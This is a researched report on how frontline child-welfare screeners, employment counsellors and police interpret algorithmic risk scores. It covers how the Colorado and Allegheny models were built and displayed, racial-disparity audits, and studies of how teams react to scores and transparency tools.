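# Transparency tools for frontline public workers who use algorithmic risk scores

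## Frontline workers, their discretion and the scores they are given

Frontline workers are public employees who decide individual cases with some freedom of judgment. Examples include a social worker weighing whether a report of child abuse warrants a visit, an employment counsellor choosing what help to offer a jobseeker, and a police officer answering a call. Researchers call these workers street-level bureaucrats, and use the term "discretion" for the freedom that rules leave them to judge a case on its particulars. Over the last decade or so, some of their agencies have started giving them a risk score, a number that ranks a person or case by the predicted chance of a specified event, known as the model's prediction target. In Colorado's child protection model, for instance, the target is a child's removal from home within two years.

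A transparency tool is anything the worker sees with a score or other computed output that helps the worker understand, check or question it. It may be a sentence stating the prediction target, or a chart of factors (the pieces of information the model uses) that shows each factor's contribution, the amount by which it raises or lowers the prediction in that case. How useful the tool is depends a good deal on the job the worker was already doing before scores were introduced.

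### Discretion and the case against it

The standard account of frontline work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who held that frontline workers' decisions in effect make policy. A legislature can declare that the state will protect children from neglect, but it cannot settle in advance whether a ten-year-old alone at home until seven in the evening counts as neglected, or whether it matters that a neighbour looks in. A caseworker has to decide, usually with too many cases and too little time for each. So workers ration their attention, fall back on routines and choose when to be lenient. According to the summary in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), those choices determined what welfare became for a particular person.

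The conditions Lipsky described are easy to find in child protection today. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where a supervisor and up to three caseworkers have one hour to screen as many as four reports of maltreatment, which leaves fifteen minutes for each when there are four. Screening is not the team members' main task; they sign up for it several times a month. On busy days, the supervisor alone decides the reports the team did not reach.

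Discretion lets officials fit decisions to circumstances no rule-maker foresaw, but it also lets two officials treat the same family differently for no reason that either could defend. Haim and Vaithianathan trace this worry to the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who warned in 1969 about arbitrariness in administrative discretion. Decades of reform do not seem to have removed that arbitrariness from child welfare. A systematic review led by Hall describes child welfare decisions as still unreliable and inconsistent, and cites earlier work in which a worker's own aversion to risk affected the assessment of a child's safety.

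Good and bad variation are hard to tell apart from the outside. In the western county, morning teams sent 48 percent of their cases for investigation and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 out of 20 in both sessions. The gap may reflect the arbitrariness Davis had in mind, but the morning teams also heard more allegations of physical and sexual abuse, and only they could see the score, because of a technical limit in the county's software. We therefore can't tell from the raw gap how much of the difference was justified.

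By the turn of the century, many agencies had adopted computers as an apparent remedy for inconsistent decisions. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, examined how this had changed the work of Lipsky's frontline workers. In their account, the worker first moves behind a screen and fills in fields that the software prescribes. Later, in areas such as student grants and traffic fines, the software issues the decision and nobody handles the individual case. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion survives but moves to the people who design the system and translate the law into code. Dedyaev notes that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, but softening an encoded rule means redesigning the system.

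Later writers replied that this view was too one-sided. In a 2015 review of the debate, Aurélien Buffat contrasted the thesis that technology curtails discretion with the thesis that it enables discretion by giving workers information and resources they can use in their own way. Risk scores don't fit neatly under either thesis. The worker formally keeps the decision, unlike with an automated traffic fine, but someone else has already chosen the event to predict and the factors to predict it from. In the Colorado trial that Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together*, the designers and their local partners agreed on the factors, and workers could have looked up nearly all of the same information by hand. The designers there seem to have gained some discretion without the workers losing theirs, at least formally.

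The effect of a risk score depends on how workers use it. An override is a decision that departs from what the score, or a rule attached to it, suggests. A worker may rarely override because the model is good, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Heavy workloads make automation bias more likely. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) warns that a decision tool can become a "safe default" for busy staff in a high-stakes job and shift accountability away from them. The opposite habit is selective adherence, where a worker follows the computer's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. Such a worker looks independent, but the score adds little to their decisions.

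### Three settings

The fullest evidence comes from child protection screening. To screen in a report is to send it for investigation, and to screen it out is to record it without investigating. According to *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), American agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018 and screened in 56 percent of them, and investigators found abuse or neglect in only 16.8 percent of the cases screened in. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can damage a family's standing, income and peace of mind. Who makes the screening decision varies from place to place. In Colorado, a team decides in minutes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline call workers decide, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They have access to hundreds of administrative data elements but cannot realistically go through them systematically. The score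 condenses those records, and its stated purpose is to help when the call itself is inconclusive or incomplete.

Public employment services face a slower version of the same problem. Most people who register as unemployed will find work without much help, and the agency wants to identify early those who will not. The model typically predicts whether a person will still be out of work after a set period, such as six months or a year, and the agency uses the score to ration counselling hours and training places. A counsellor usually decides what to offer in an interview with the jobseeker and can revisit the decision at the next appointment, whereas a child protection team cannot easily revisit a report it has screened out. Whether a high predicted risk brings a person more help or less is a policy choice, and a counsellor who misunderstands that choice can misuse an accurate score.

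Police officers can have almost no time to consider a risk score. Eiermann and colleagues, in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, include officers deciding how to respond to emergency calls among the frontline officials whose decisions increasingly incorporate such scores. Commanders may use scores for places when they plan patrols, and officers may use scores for people they are about to meet. Commanders have time during planning to ask where a score came from, but an officer on the way to a call has no chance to discuss it, so any explanation has to be short enough to take in at a glance or be given earlier, in training.

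All of these fields also share a problem researchers call selective labels, in which some outcomes are seen only for cases where the agency acted. A child protection agency learns what an investigation would find only if it investigates. Police record many offences because they were there to notice them. This makes it hard to evaluate a worker's decision or a model's score, and it is one reason why agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

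### How current the practice is

These tools are spreading in the United States, though few agencies use them so far. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare funding, wrote in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that most child welfare agencies still rely on manual risk assessments, which are questionnaires with preset questions and weights. ACF strongly prefers predictive models, but it is also funding the change, so its comparison is best read as a sponsor's position.

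The money comes through a grant programme that ACF set out in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). The programme offered $6 million in total for ten three-year projects, with awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, and only state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies could apply. ACF said it was particularly interested in uses such as making hotline intake decisions more consistent and accurate, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, and balancing staff workloads. Applicants also had to explain how they would set risk thresholds and what opportunities they would leave for discretion through "clinical overrides".

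*ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), published by ACF's technical assistance service on 13 August, lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Projects were due to start on 30 September, so results will take some time. The recipients' plans differ. Nebraska intends to build and maintain its own platform rather than buy one, according to the state's announcement, *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*.

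Los Angeles County has been extending a risk stratification pilot office by office. LA County DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) records its expansion to three more regional offices in June 2025, seven in February 2026, five in April and the last one in June. The county's quality team has also used the scores to examine workers' discretion after the fact, by reviewing reports about Black children that the hotline had screened in although the model rated them low risk.

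### From the hotline to the decision in Colorado

Colorado counties reviewed child welfare reports in teams before they had a risk score. In Jefferson County, groups of three to five social workers, supervisors and managers, called RED ("Review, Evaluate and Direct") teams, consider each report together. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *In Colorado, Making Smarter Decisions About Child Welfare Investigations* credits these teams and better data with reducing the share of reported children whose cases led to an investigation, from 51 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2018.

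In early 2017 neighbouring Douglas County commissioned researchers to explore whether predictive modelling could improve its screening. As part of a feasibility study, they calculated scores for reports that staff had already screened. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), staff had screened out a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and screened in a large proportion of those with the lowest. The mismatch suggests that staff may have made mistakes, but it does not prove this, since they were applying a legal test to a particular allegation and the score measures something else. The county later adopted a tool.

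Grimon and Mills describe the full procedure in one of the state's largest counties, where their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. It begins when someone calls the hotline and a worker writes down the allegations. Three-quarters of reports come from people who are legally required to report, such as school staff, police and medical professionals. In the Colorado county that Zytek and colleagues observed, a supervisor can screen in a report on the spot if a child appears to be in serious and immediate danger. Most reports go to a team meeting, normally the next weekday morning.

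Three or four teams meet each morning in the trial county. Each team has about five members, drawn from a pool of roughly 170, and is led by at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family's records while another types the main points into a shared document. The team reviews the allegation, any earlier contact with child protection, criminal justice records and anything else the agency knows from past investigations.

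Someone first reads the whole narrative of the call aloud. Then a team member, usually the supervisor, opens the tool and looks up the score of each child in the household, from 1 for the lowest risk of removal to 20 for the highest. Consulting the tool is voluntary, and the team may ignore the score. Reading the narrative first seems sensible, because the model's inputs do not include the current allegation. Much of the team's domain knowledge, meaning what workers know about their field from training, experience and the case at hand, bears on that allegation.

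Managers trained the workers not to decide on the score alone. In one training example, a child has no history but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, so state law requires an investigation however low the score. In another, a child with a long history may score near the top, but the team should not send an investigator if the new allegation would not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

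The team then talks until it reaches a unanimous decision. Zytek and colleagues watched screeners at work before they had the tool and found that a team spent five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details, with about one to two minutes of discussion before the decision. Screeners have to fit any explanation of a score into those minutes.

In the trial county, the teams screened in about 30 percent of reports, compared with a national average of around 50 percent. An investigator then visits the family and has 60 days to complete the risk and safety forms. Investigators have no access to the tool, so the score is meant to affect who gets a visit but not what happens during it. Some families who are screened out are offered voluntary services or another kind of visit, and the rest hear nothing.

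### Transparent to whom

Workers who used the Colorado model knew what kinds of information went into it and what it predicted, but the tool didn't explain why a particular child's score was high or low. The public could find the complete list of candidate factors, but not which of them the finished model used, because the designers and the county had agreed not to disclose that. When the team screened out a report, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them, let alone that a computer had scored their children.

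The worker, the public and the person assessed therefore need different kinds of transparency. A published technical report lets journalists and researchers examine a model, but a screener with two minutes to decide will not open it. A chart of factor contributions might help the screener but still leave a parent with no notice and no way to correct a mistaken record. ACF's grant notice pairs transparency with community trust in one objective and puts the workforce in another, under adoption and use. This common division can leave it unclear where the worker's own need to understand a score belongs. That need also affects parents, because a worker who never received the reasons for a score cannot pass them on to a parent who asks.

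## What a score measures and how it reaches the screen

To explain a score, a worker has to know what the number estimates and which records went into it. Developers collect past cases, choose a prediction target, list the factors, and then fit a model that turns one child's factors into a probability. They and the agency then decide how to show that probability to a team that has a few minutes for each report. Most of these choices are hard to guess from the number alone.

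### From old reports to a probability

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, built the models for both Douglas County and the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial. For Douglas County, it started with 221,519 records of reports made in eleven Colorado counties from January 2015 to September 2016. Each record pairs one child with one report, so a report that names a victim and two siblings produces three records. The trial county's model used about 500,000 such records, dated 2010 to 2014, from that county and others in the state.

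The developers then tried predicting four outcomes for Douglas County: removal within 12 or 24 months if the agency had screened the report in, and a new report within 12 or 24 months if it had screened the report out. They settled on removal within 24 months, so the score estimates how likely removal is in that period if the agency investigates. Short descriptions of the tool usually drop the condition "if screened in". The condition is needed because the records of screened-out children can't show whether an investigation would have ended in removal, a problem known as selective labels.

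The screening tool at Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, instead estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, investigated again, or both. Investigations are far more common than removals, so the same probability would have been much less alarming in Oregon than in Colorado.

Next came the factors. The Douglas County developers generated 501 candidates and took out 41 that related to race, which left 460.

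| Group of factors | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 51 | Age and gender of the child, parents and other people named |
| Child welfare history | 155 | Earlier allegations, reports and placements, counted over 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |
| Public benefits | 218 | Programmes used, time spent on them, sanctions |
| Active cases | 10 | Open court and child welfare cases |
| Current report | 26 | Number of alleged victims, other children and alleged perpetrators |

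Almost half of the candidate factors concern public benefits, but a large group of factors doesn't necessarily contribute much to the prediction. Grimon and Mills found that most of the predictive power of the trial county's model, which used several hundred factors, came from the household's past involvement with child protection.

The score depends on finding the right records. Douglas County's systems linked people to their histories only when name, social security number and date of birth all matched. If a caller didn't know a stepfather's date of birth, the model would compute the score without part of his history. A low score can therefore reflect an uneventful past or an incomplete file. The developers tested the linking on 8,117 people, judged it very good, and proposed extra rules that the county adopted. The matching runs overnight, so urgent reports get no score.

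The developers fitted the model with logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, multiplies the weight by the factor's value for a particular child, and adds the results to a starting constant. If the total is z, the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^−z). A total of −4 gives 1.8 percent, −3 gives 4.7 percent, −1 gives 27 percent and 0 gives 50 percent. So a factor that adds 1 to the total can raise one child's probability by three percentage points and another's by twenty-three, depending on the rest of the file.

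With 460 factors, ordinary regression would give some weight to nearly all of them, including those that lined up with removals in these particular records by chance. The developers dealt with this through a technique called the lasso, which makes weight costly. The computer looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the weights),

where λ is a number that sets the price. A factor keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the weight costs. Weak factors end up at exactly zero and drop out of the model, and a higher λ drops more of them.

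Informative factors can drop out too. The number of reports in the past 12 months overlaps heavily with the number in the past 24, so the model may give all the weight to one and none to the other. A worker who learns that a factor dropped out therefore cannot conclude that it is unrelated to removal.

The centre also tried two methods that combine many decision trees. One of them, XGBoost, predicted better than the lasso on the 30 percent of records set aside for testing. The developers chose the lasso anyway because it was easier to run and interpret. That seems a reasonable choice, but the screening teams benefited little from the easier interpretation because their screen showed none of the weights.

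Grimon and Mills report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 for the trial county's model. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At 0.76, the model ranks about one in four such pairs in the wrong order. Allegheny County's model scored 0.72, even though its developers had more kinds of data. Grimon and Mills attribute the difference to Colorado's larger set of past cases.

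### The 1 to 20 scale

The score that teams discuss is a rank. The developers sorted the predicted probabilities in their research data and divided them into twenty equal-sized groups, so the lowest-risk 5 percent of records got a 1 and the highest-risk 5 percent got a 20. A one-point increase doesn't represent the same increase in risk everywhere on the scale.

In the trial county, a score of 1 meant a predicted chance of removal within two years of less than 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Each point adds about one percentage point on average between 1 and 15, and nearly seven between 15 and 20. A team that treats the step from 8 to 10 like the step from 18 to 20 is therefore misreading the scale. Even at a score of 20, the model predicts that slightly more than half of the children will not be removed in that period.

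The same score also means different things in different places. In Douglas County, a 20 corresponded to a 35 percent risk and any score below 9 to a risk of less than 5 percent, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). A 20 in the trial county carried a risk more than a third higher. The two models had different training data, and each scale depends on the cases that the developers used to set its cut-offs. For Douglas County, the developers used cases from the entire greater Denver area. Douglas is a wealthy suburb with fewer high-risk families, so it gets more low scores than it would if scores were spread evenly.

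It isn't entirely clear whether Douglas County's own past cases were used to train its model. The developers list the county among their eleven, but Eiermann and colleagues write that the training data did not include it.

A scale can also go out of date, because a model trained on reports from 2015 and 2016 scores families in later years. The developers therefore set up an alert for any factor whose 100-day average stays for 30 days more than three standard deviations from its value in the research data. They admit that this can miss serious errors. If half the people in the data were men and someone swapped the codes for men and women, the averages would not change.

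### Between the score and the decision

The team would still have work to do even if the model were perfectly accurate, partly because the trial county's model leaves out the current allegation. The child's score would have been the same if the caller had reported a broken arm instead of a dirty kitchen. Douglas County's model includes the 26 factors about the current report, but they mostly record who is named and in what role. The team therefore has to judge what the history means for the current allegation, such as whether two old neglect reports make a new bruise more worrying.

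Removal is also an action the agency takes, and only an indirect sign of harm. A child may suffer badly and stay at home because nobody reports it, and a removal may partly reflect the caution of a caseworker or judge. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) is an audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation. It warns of a feedback loop in which a high score makes an investigation more likely, and the investigation can lead to a removal, which then looks like proof that the score was right.

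The Colorado developers accept that removal is a "proxy" and checked their scores against more direct evidence of harm. Of the cases where a child later had a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident on file, about 27 percent had scored 19 or 20 in a report more than 60 days earlier, although only a tenth of all scores are that high. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the developers used the highest score from any earlier report. Grimon and Mills separately checked the scores against hospital records that the developers never had. Among children whose scores the teams could not see, higher scores were associated with more hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment.

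The score tracks harm on average, but the evidence is weaker for Black children. In the Denver data, children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident. The ratio was 5.6 for Hispanic children and 1.4 for Black children. The 95 percent confidence interval for Black children ran from 0.5 to 3.9, which is compatible with no relationship. The numbers are small and the groups' intervals overlap, but the developers still advised that screeners should know about the difference.

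The legal test for investigating can also conflict with the score, as in the training examples that the trial county's workers discussed. The developers studied past decisions in Douglas County, where staff had screened in 46 percent of children with a score of 1. Only 0.3 percent of those children went into placement within two years. Staff had screened out over 40 percent of children with a score of 20, and 27 percent of those were later reported again and placed. The developers call both proportions excessive. The 27 percent is troubling, but the law may have left staff no choice in some cases at either end of the scale.

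These gaps are smaller for a jobseeker's score. An employment agency can fit the same kind of model to data on past registrants to predict who will still be out of work in a year. Its records usually show how long each person stayed registered, including people it did little to help, so selective labels are less of a problem. Long unemployment is also close to what the counsellor wants to prevent. But the agency's own actions still affect the data. If counsellors gave training places to the people they were most worried about, and the training worked, the model will underestimate the risk for similar people who get no training. The counsellor also learns things in the interview that may not be in any record, such as a job offer or a sick parent, just as the screening team learns of the allegation from the call.

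### What the display emphasises

In the trial county, the tool's screen listed every child's score but displayed the highest most prominently. In a sample screen with scores of 16, 15 and 17, the 17 is at the top left, above a small plot of the chance of removal at each score. Douglas County's screen had a dial for the score and a graph of placement rates. Both screens showed percentages as well as scores, but workers in the trial county seem to have discussed only the 1 to 20 score. That is unfortunate, because someone could easily mistake 17 out of 20 for an 85 percent risk, when the true figure is between 14 and 48 percent.

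One sensible reason to emphasise the highest score is that an investigator visits a household, and the team doesn't want to overlook the child at greatest risk because a sibling scored low. But this rule raises the scores of larger families. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with one child would have a 15 percent chance of at least one score of 18 or more, and a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller.

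Allegheny County's call workers saw only the highest score or a label for the whole household. Under the rules described in the ACLU audit, a household was "high risk" if anyone in it scored 18 or more and at least one child was under 16. Staff then had to screen the report in unless a supervisor overrode the rule. If every score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven, the household was "low risk" and the tool recommended screening the report out. Other households got no recommendation.

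The audit gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old. If the screen showed the three scores separately, the screener would see that the alleged victim is at low predicted risk, but under the county's rules the screener would see a high-risk household. Colours can have the same effect as labels. If a designer colours the dial red from 18 upwards, the screen has a threshold even if the agency never adopted one.

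Gerchick and colleagues found that when each child had a separate score, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rules, 33 percent of Black households were labeled "high risk", compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. Family size did not explain the gap, since Black households also had higher scores than non-Black households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly tested the tool on individual children, but the county used it on households, where the audit found that it often performed worse.

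The auditors also questioned the choice of factors. Allegheny's model drew on jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records, and some factors recorded whether a person had *ever* been in one of these systems or eligible for certain benefits. A family cannot change such a factor. When the auditors refitted the model without the "ever" factors, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have dropped them with almost no loss of measured accuracy. Dropping them would have removed little of the racial gap, however. Among reports with five or more people, the difference in recommended investigations between Black and non-Black households fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

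These results come mainly from reports made between 2010 and 2014 and from a version of the tool that the county has since replaced, though the auditors believed that several of the same design choices remained. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's human services department had earlier defended its general approach in its answers to frequently asked questions, citing an ethical review before the launch and outside evaluations of the tool's operation and impact (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the developers' changes to the factors, the modelling method and the county's rules.

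However, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in screening decisions. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool. Their study examined how decisions changed when workers got the tool, while the audit compared the labels that Black and non-Black households received. The findings are compatible because a tool can label two groups unequally and still make decisions less unequal than they were before.

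*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critique based on the county's own documents, reports that Allegheny held six community meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but no parents who had been investigated. When the meetings turned to whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. That may have settled privacy worries, but it did not address whether a teenager's score should decide how the county responds to a call about a five-year-old.

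## How workers interpret a score

Eiermann and colleagues studied recordings of screening meetings, which Douglas County agreed to film soon after it introduced its risk score tool. The recordings are a more direct record than researchers usually get by comparing decisions made with and without scores, or by asking workers afterwards what they did. The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. The transcripts cover 207 reports. The filming was part of a randomised trial, so only some teams could see scores.

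On average, a team spent about 12 minutes on a report, though some took one minute and others up to 40. Teams spent roughly three minutes going through the family's history, four and a half reading the new report, and just under three on the first discussion. The quickest cases were clear ones, such as a family with no history and an allegation well below the legal threshold. Most were harder, because callers left out important details or divorcing parents made accusations that the team couldn't verify. Teams would probably welcome a second opinion most in these cases.

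### Agreement, indifference and surprise

The teams opened the score after their first discussion, when they already leaned toward a decision. If the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. One worker found it "nice" that a low score followed a decision to screen out. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker question a score that matched the team's view.

Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". A team can only screen a report in or out, and a 12 doesn't clearly favour either. The percentages on the same screen might have helped, since a team could have agreed to lean towards investigating when the chance of removal was above a certain level. But no team did this, and they discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

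This habit probably misled at least one team. Its members were still unsure after a long discussion of a complex report, and they took the score of 8 to reflect their own uncertainty. In Douglas County, however, the predicted risk of removal at that score was below 5 percent, a fairly reassuring result.

Workers discussed the score longest when it surprised them. Some teams guessed the number before looking and expected a long history to push it up. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and the score was 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the worker decided to stick with 8. Workers typically responded to surprising scores this way, looking for faults in the model rather than revising their own assessments.

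### Three explanations for a surprising score

Some workers thought the model put too much weight on the past. One team that screened out a report with a score of 19 pointed out that the concerns about the parents' substance use were old and that the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a mother had injured her child during an altercation. A worker said the team would investigate regardless of the score, and guessed that without the family's history the score would have been 1, because the model had no description of the injury.

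Workers in Allegheny County also questioned the relevance of old criminal records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), from the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota, quotes a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and the present. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a call screener who disregarded a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade. Largely the same researchers produced both papers, so neither independently confirms the other.

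Workers in Douglas County also explained some scores by suggesting that the model overreacted to single factors. They suspected that parental drinking raised scores sharply, though they gave it little weight themselves unless it endangered the child, such as when a parent drove the child while drunk. In one case where the parents had been sober for two weeks, the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol". But some workers wanted certain factors to dominate. They said that a death in the family should produce a high score, and one thought the tool would be faulty if it did not. Workers could not check how much each factor affected a score because the screen did not show the weights.

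The third explanation was that the score lacked context. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, when the child was temporarily staying with a step-parent and did not stay overnight with the biological parent. Workers also judged how far to trust the caller, and they knew which families already had a social worker or a substance abuse counsellor.

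Allegheny's workers gave similar examples. In one case, the records behind a high score included a father who was in jail and had no contact with his child, and the workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but they screened the report in because of a visiting relative who was not in the model's data. They also worried about "retaliation reports", in which parents in a dispute keep reporting each other. A string of reports can raise the score even when all of them are malicious.

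### Two changed decisions and a regression

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports for which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. The child had lacerations that could have come from scratching. After the team saw a score of 16, a worker argued that they could not rule out abuse and urged the others to revise the decision. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

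The researchers also used logistic regression to test whether teams were more likely to screen in reports with higher scores. The estimated odds of screening in fell by about 2% with each additional point, but this association was not statistically significant (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04).

With so few reports, that estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.06. If teams screened in 40 percent of the reports that scored 5, the interval would be compatible with their screening in anywhere from about 20 to 54 percent of the reports that scored 15. The regression makes a strong positive association unlikely, but a moderate association in either direction remains possible.

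Eiermann and colleagues treat the result as confirmation that scores rarely led workers to reconsider. I put less weight on it than they do, because an association between scores and decisions is a poor measure of influence. Teams that never saw a score could still screen in more high-scoring reports, since they read much of the same history that the score is based on. The association could also be close to zero because teams base most decisions on the current allegation. The transcripts are better evidence, since they record what workers said when the score appeared.

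The transcripts also have limits. The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, the tool was new, and the county has since updated it. Douglas County's teams were also free to disregard the score, and workers elsewhere may face more pressure to follow it. Still, the transcripts show that workers can be indifferent to scores without being hostile to computers. Eiermann and colleagues found no organised resistance and no sign that workers felt the tool threatened their authority.

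### Theories built from experience

Workers had to guess at the reasons for a score because they knew little about the model. Some in Douglas County admitted that they had not read the training materials. Others assumed that the model used the same records as they did, but it did not use the parents' criminal histories that the teams looked up. One worker suggested that a score was low because the only thing on file was a drink-driving charge, though the charge played no part in the score.

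The same assumption would have been more accurate in Allegheny, where the version of the model that the ACLU audited used jail records. Since 2018, Allegheny's model has also included a broad category for the type of allegation, because workers asked for it. Whether a complaint about the score is fair therefore depends on the county's model.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The tool had been in use for around five years, but most of these workers knew very little about how it worked, and one screener asked the interviewer which factors it used. The county publishes technical documents about the model but deliberately told its workers little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

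The workers taught themselves to interpret scores by betting on what a score would be and discussing puzzling ones across an open office, although the official procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to a case. One supervisor described conversations about a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. Workers can learn some patterns this way, such as that families with long histories tend to score high. But they see only the final number, so when a family has both a parent with a record and many past reports, they can't easily tell which raised the score.

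The tool seems to have influenced workers despite their doubts. Racial disparities in screening fell in the study led by Rittenhouse, which would have been very unlikely if workers had ignored the tool altogether.

Zytek and colleagues saw similar confusion in Colorado before they designed Sibyl, a set of displays that explain a score. Nineteen screeners split into three teams and reviewed real past reports, seven to nine per team, with the usual information and a score. The researchers then asked the teams how they had used each score, and identified four difficulties:

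- **Distrust.** Teams tended to disregard a score that contradicted their intuition. One was surprised by how low a score was but did not reconsider.
- **No way to settle a disagreement.** Teams sometimes ignored the score and sometimes invented a justification for it. One team did go back to the family's history to find out why a score was so high.
- **An unclear prediction target.** One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.
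- **Ethical concern.** Workers feared that colleagues might look only at the number and stop thinking critically.

The session was small and its decisions had no real consequences, but the researchers could question people immediately after they had used a score. The team that was unsure what the score meant also wanted to know how the model had calculated it.

Zytek and colleagues ruled out an *unhelpful* target as one of the difficulties because the developers had built the model to provide relevant information. That reason shows only what the developers intended, and one of the researchers had helped to build the model. Kawakami and colleagues, by contrast, found that workers in Allegheny were aware of a mismatch between what the model predicted and what they had to decide. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) describes the target as safety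 problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal within two years, whereas a call screener has to judge today's allegation. Colorado's target is nearly the same, so the mismatch is likely to exist there too, whether or not workers raised it in the session.

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) report similar findings in a conference paper, *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*. They interviewed 26 people at two county agencies and discussed the findings with 39 people in focus groups. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of information and accountability. But practitioners said they had a limited understanding of the tool, and that its predictions often did not fit the content of the report or the legal requirements. The abstract does not name the counties, but their procedure closely resembles Colorado's, so some of this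 evidence may come from the same workers.

### When workers fill in the inputs

In Colorado and Allegheny, software takes most of the inputs from existing records. Workers at a private child welfare agency in Wisconsin enter the information themselves, which gives them another way to deal with a result they dislike. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha studied the agency for two years, observing 80 meetings and interviewing 20 staff members.

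The state requires the agency to use CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item assessment of a foster child. Its designers meant it as a common language for describing a child's needs. The state now uses the answers to compute which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home is suitable and how much to pay the foster parents.

Workers change CANS answers to get the result they think the child needs. The assessment covers behaviour over the past 30 days, but staff knew of a child who had a severe crisis every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to stop working to provide full-time care. The form has no place for a predictable crisis, so staff edit the scores in advance. They also exaggerate needs to keep a good placement from ending for lack of money, and some foster parents press them to match the rate paid for a previous child.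 Experienced workers show new colleagues how to do this without raising suspicion.

A programme director at the agency objected to the word "gaming". She saw CANS as one more policy that staff had to interpret and bend for the people they serve, much as Lipsky described. But the practice means that the records no longer describe the children accurately, and some children go to therapy they don't need. The formula also lowers the payment when a child's behaviour improves, which penalises foster parents who do well.

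The same staff were far more positive about 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), a tool the agency developed itself. The team discusses a case and scores it in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the carers' capacity, and supervisors follow the scores over time. The tool doesn't predict an outcome or set a payment. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said CANS had harmed social work practice, while 15 said their decisions started from 7ei.

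Workers may have accepted 7ei partly because it reflects their own professional theory, but it also came with extensive training, regular meetings and support from experienced colleagues. The interviewees were mostly senior, and only two were case managers, the staff who deal with families every day. Saxena and Guha also report better outcomes from 7ei, but they base this on what staff told them, without a measured comparison.

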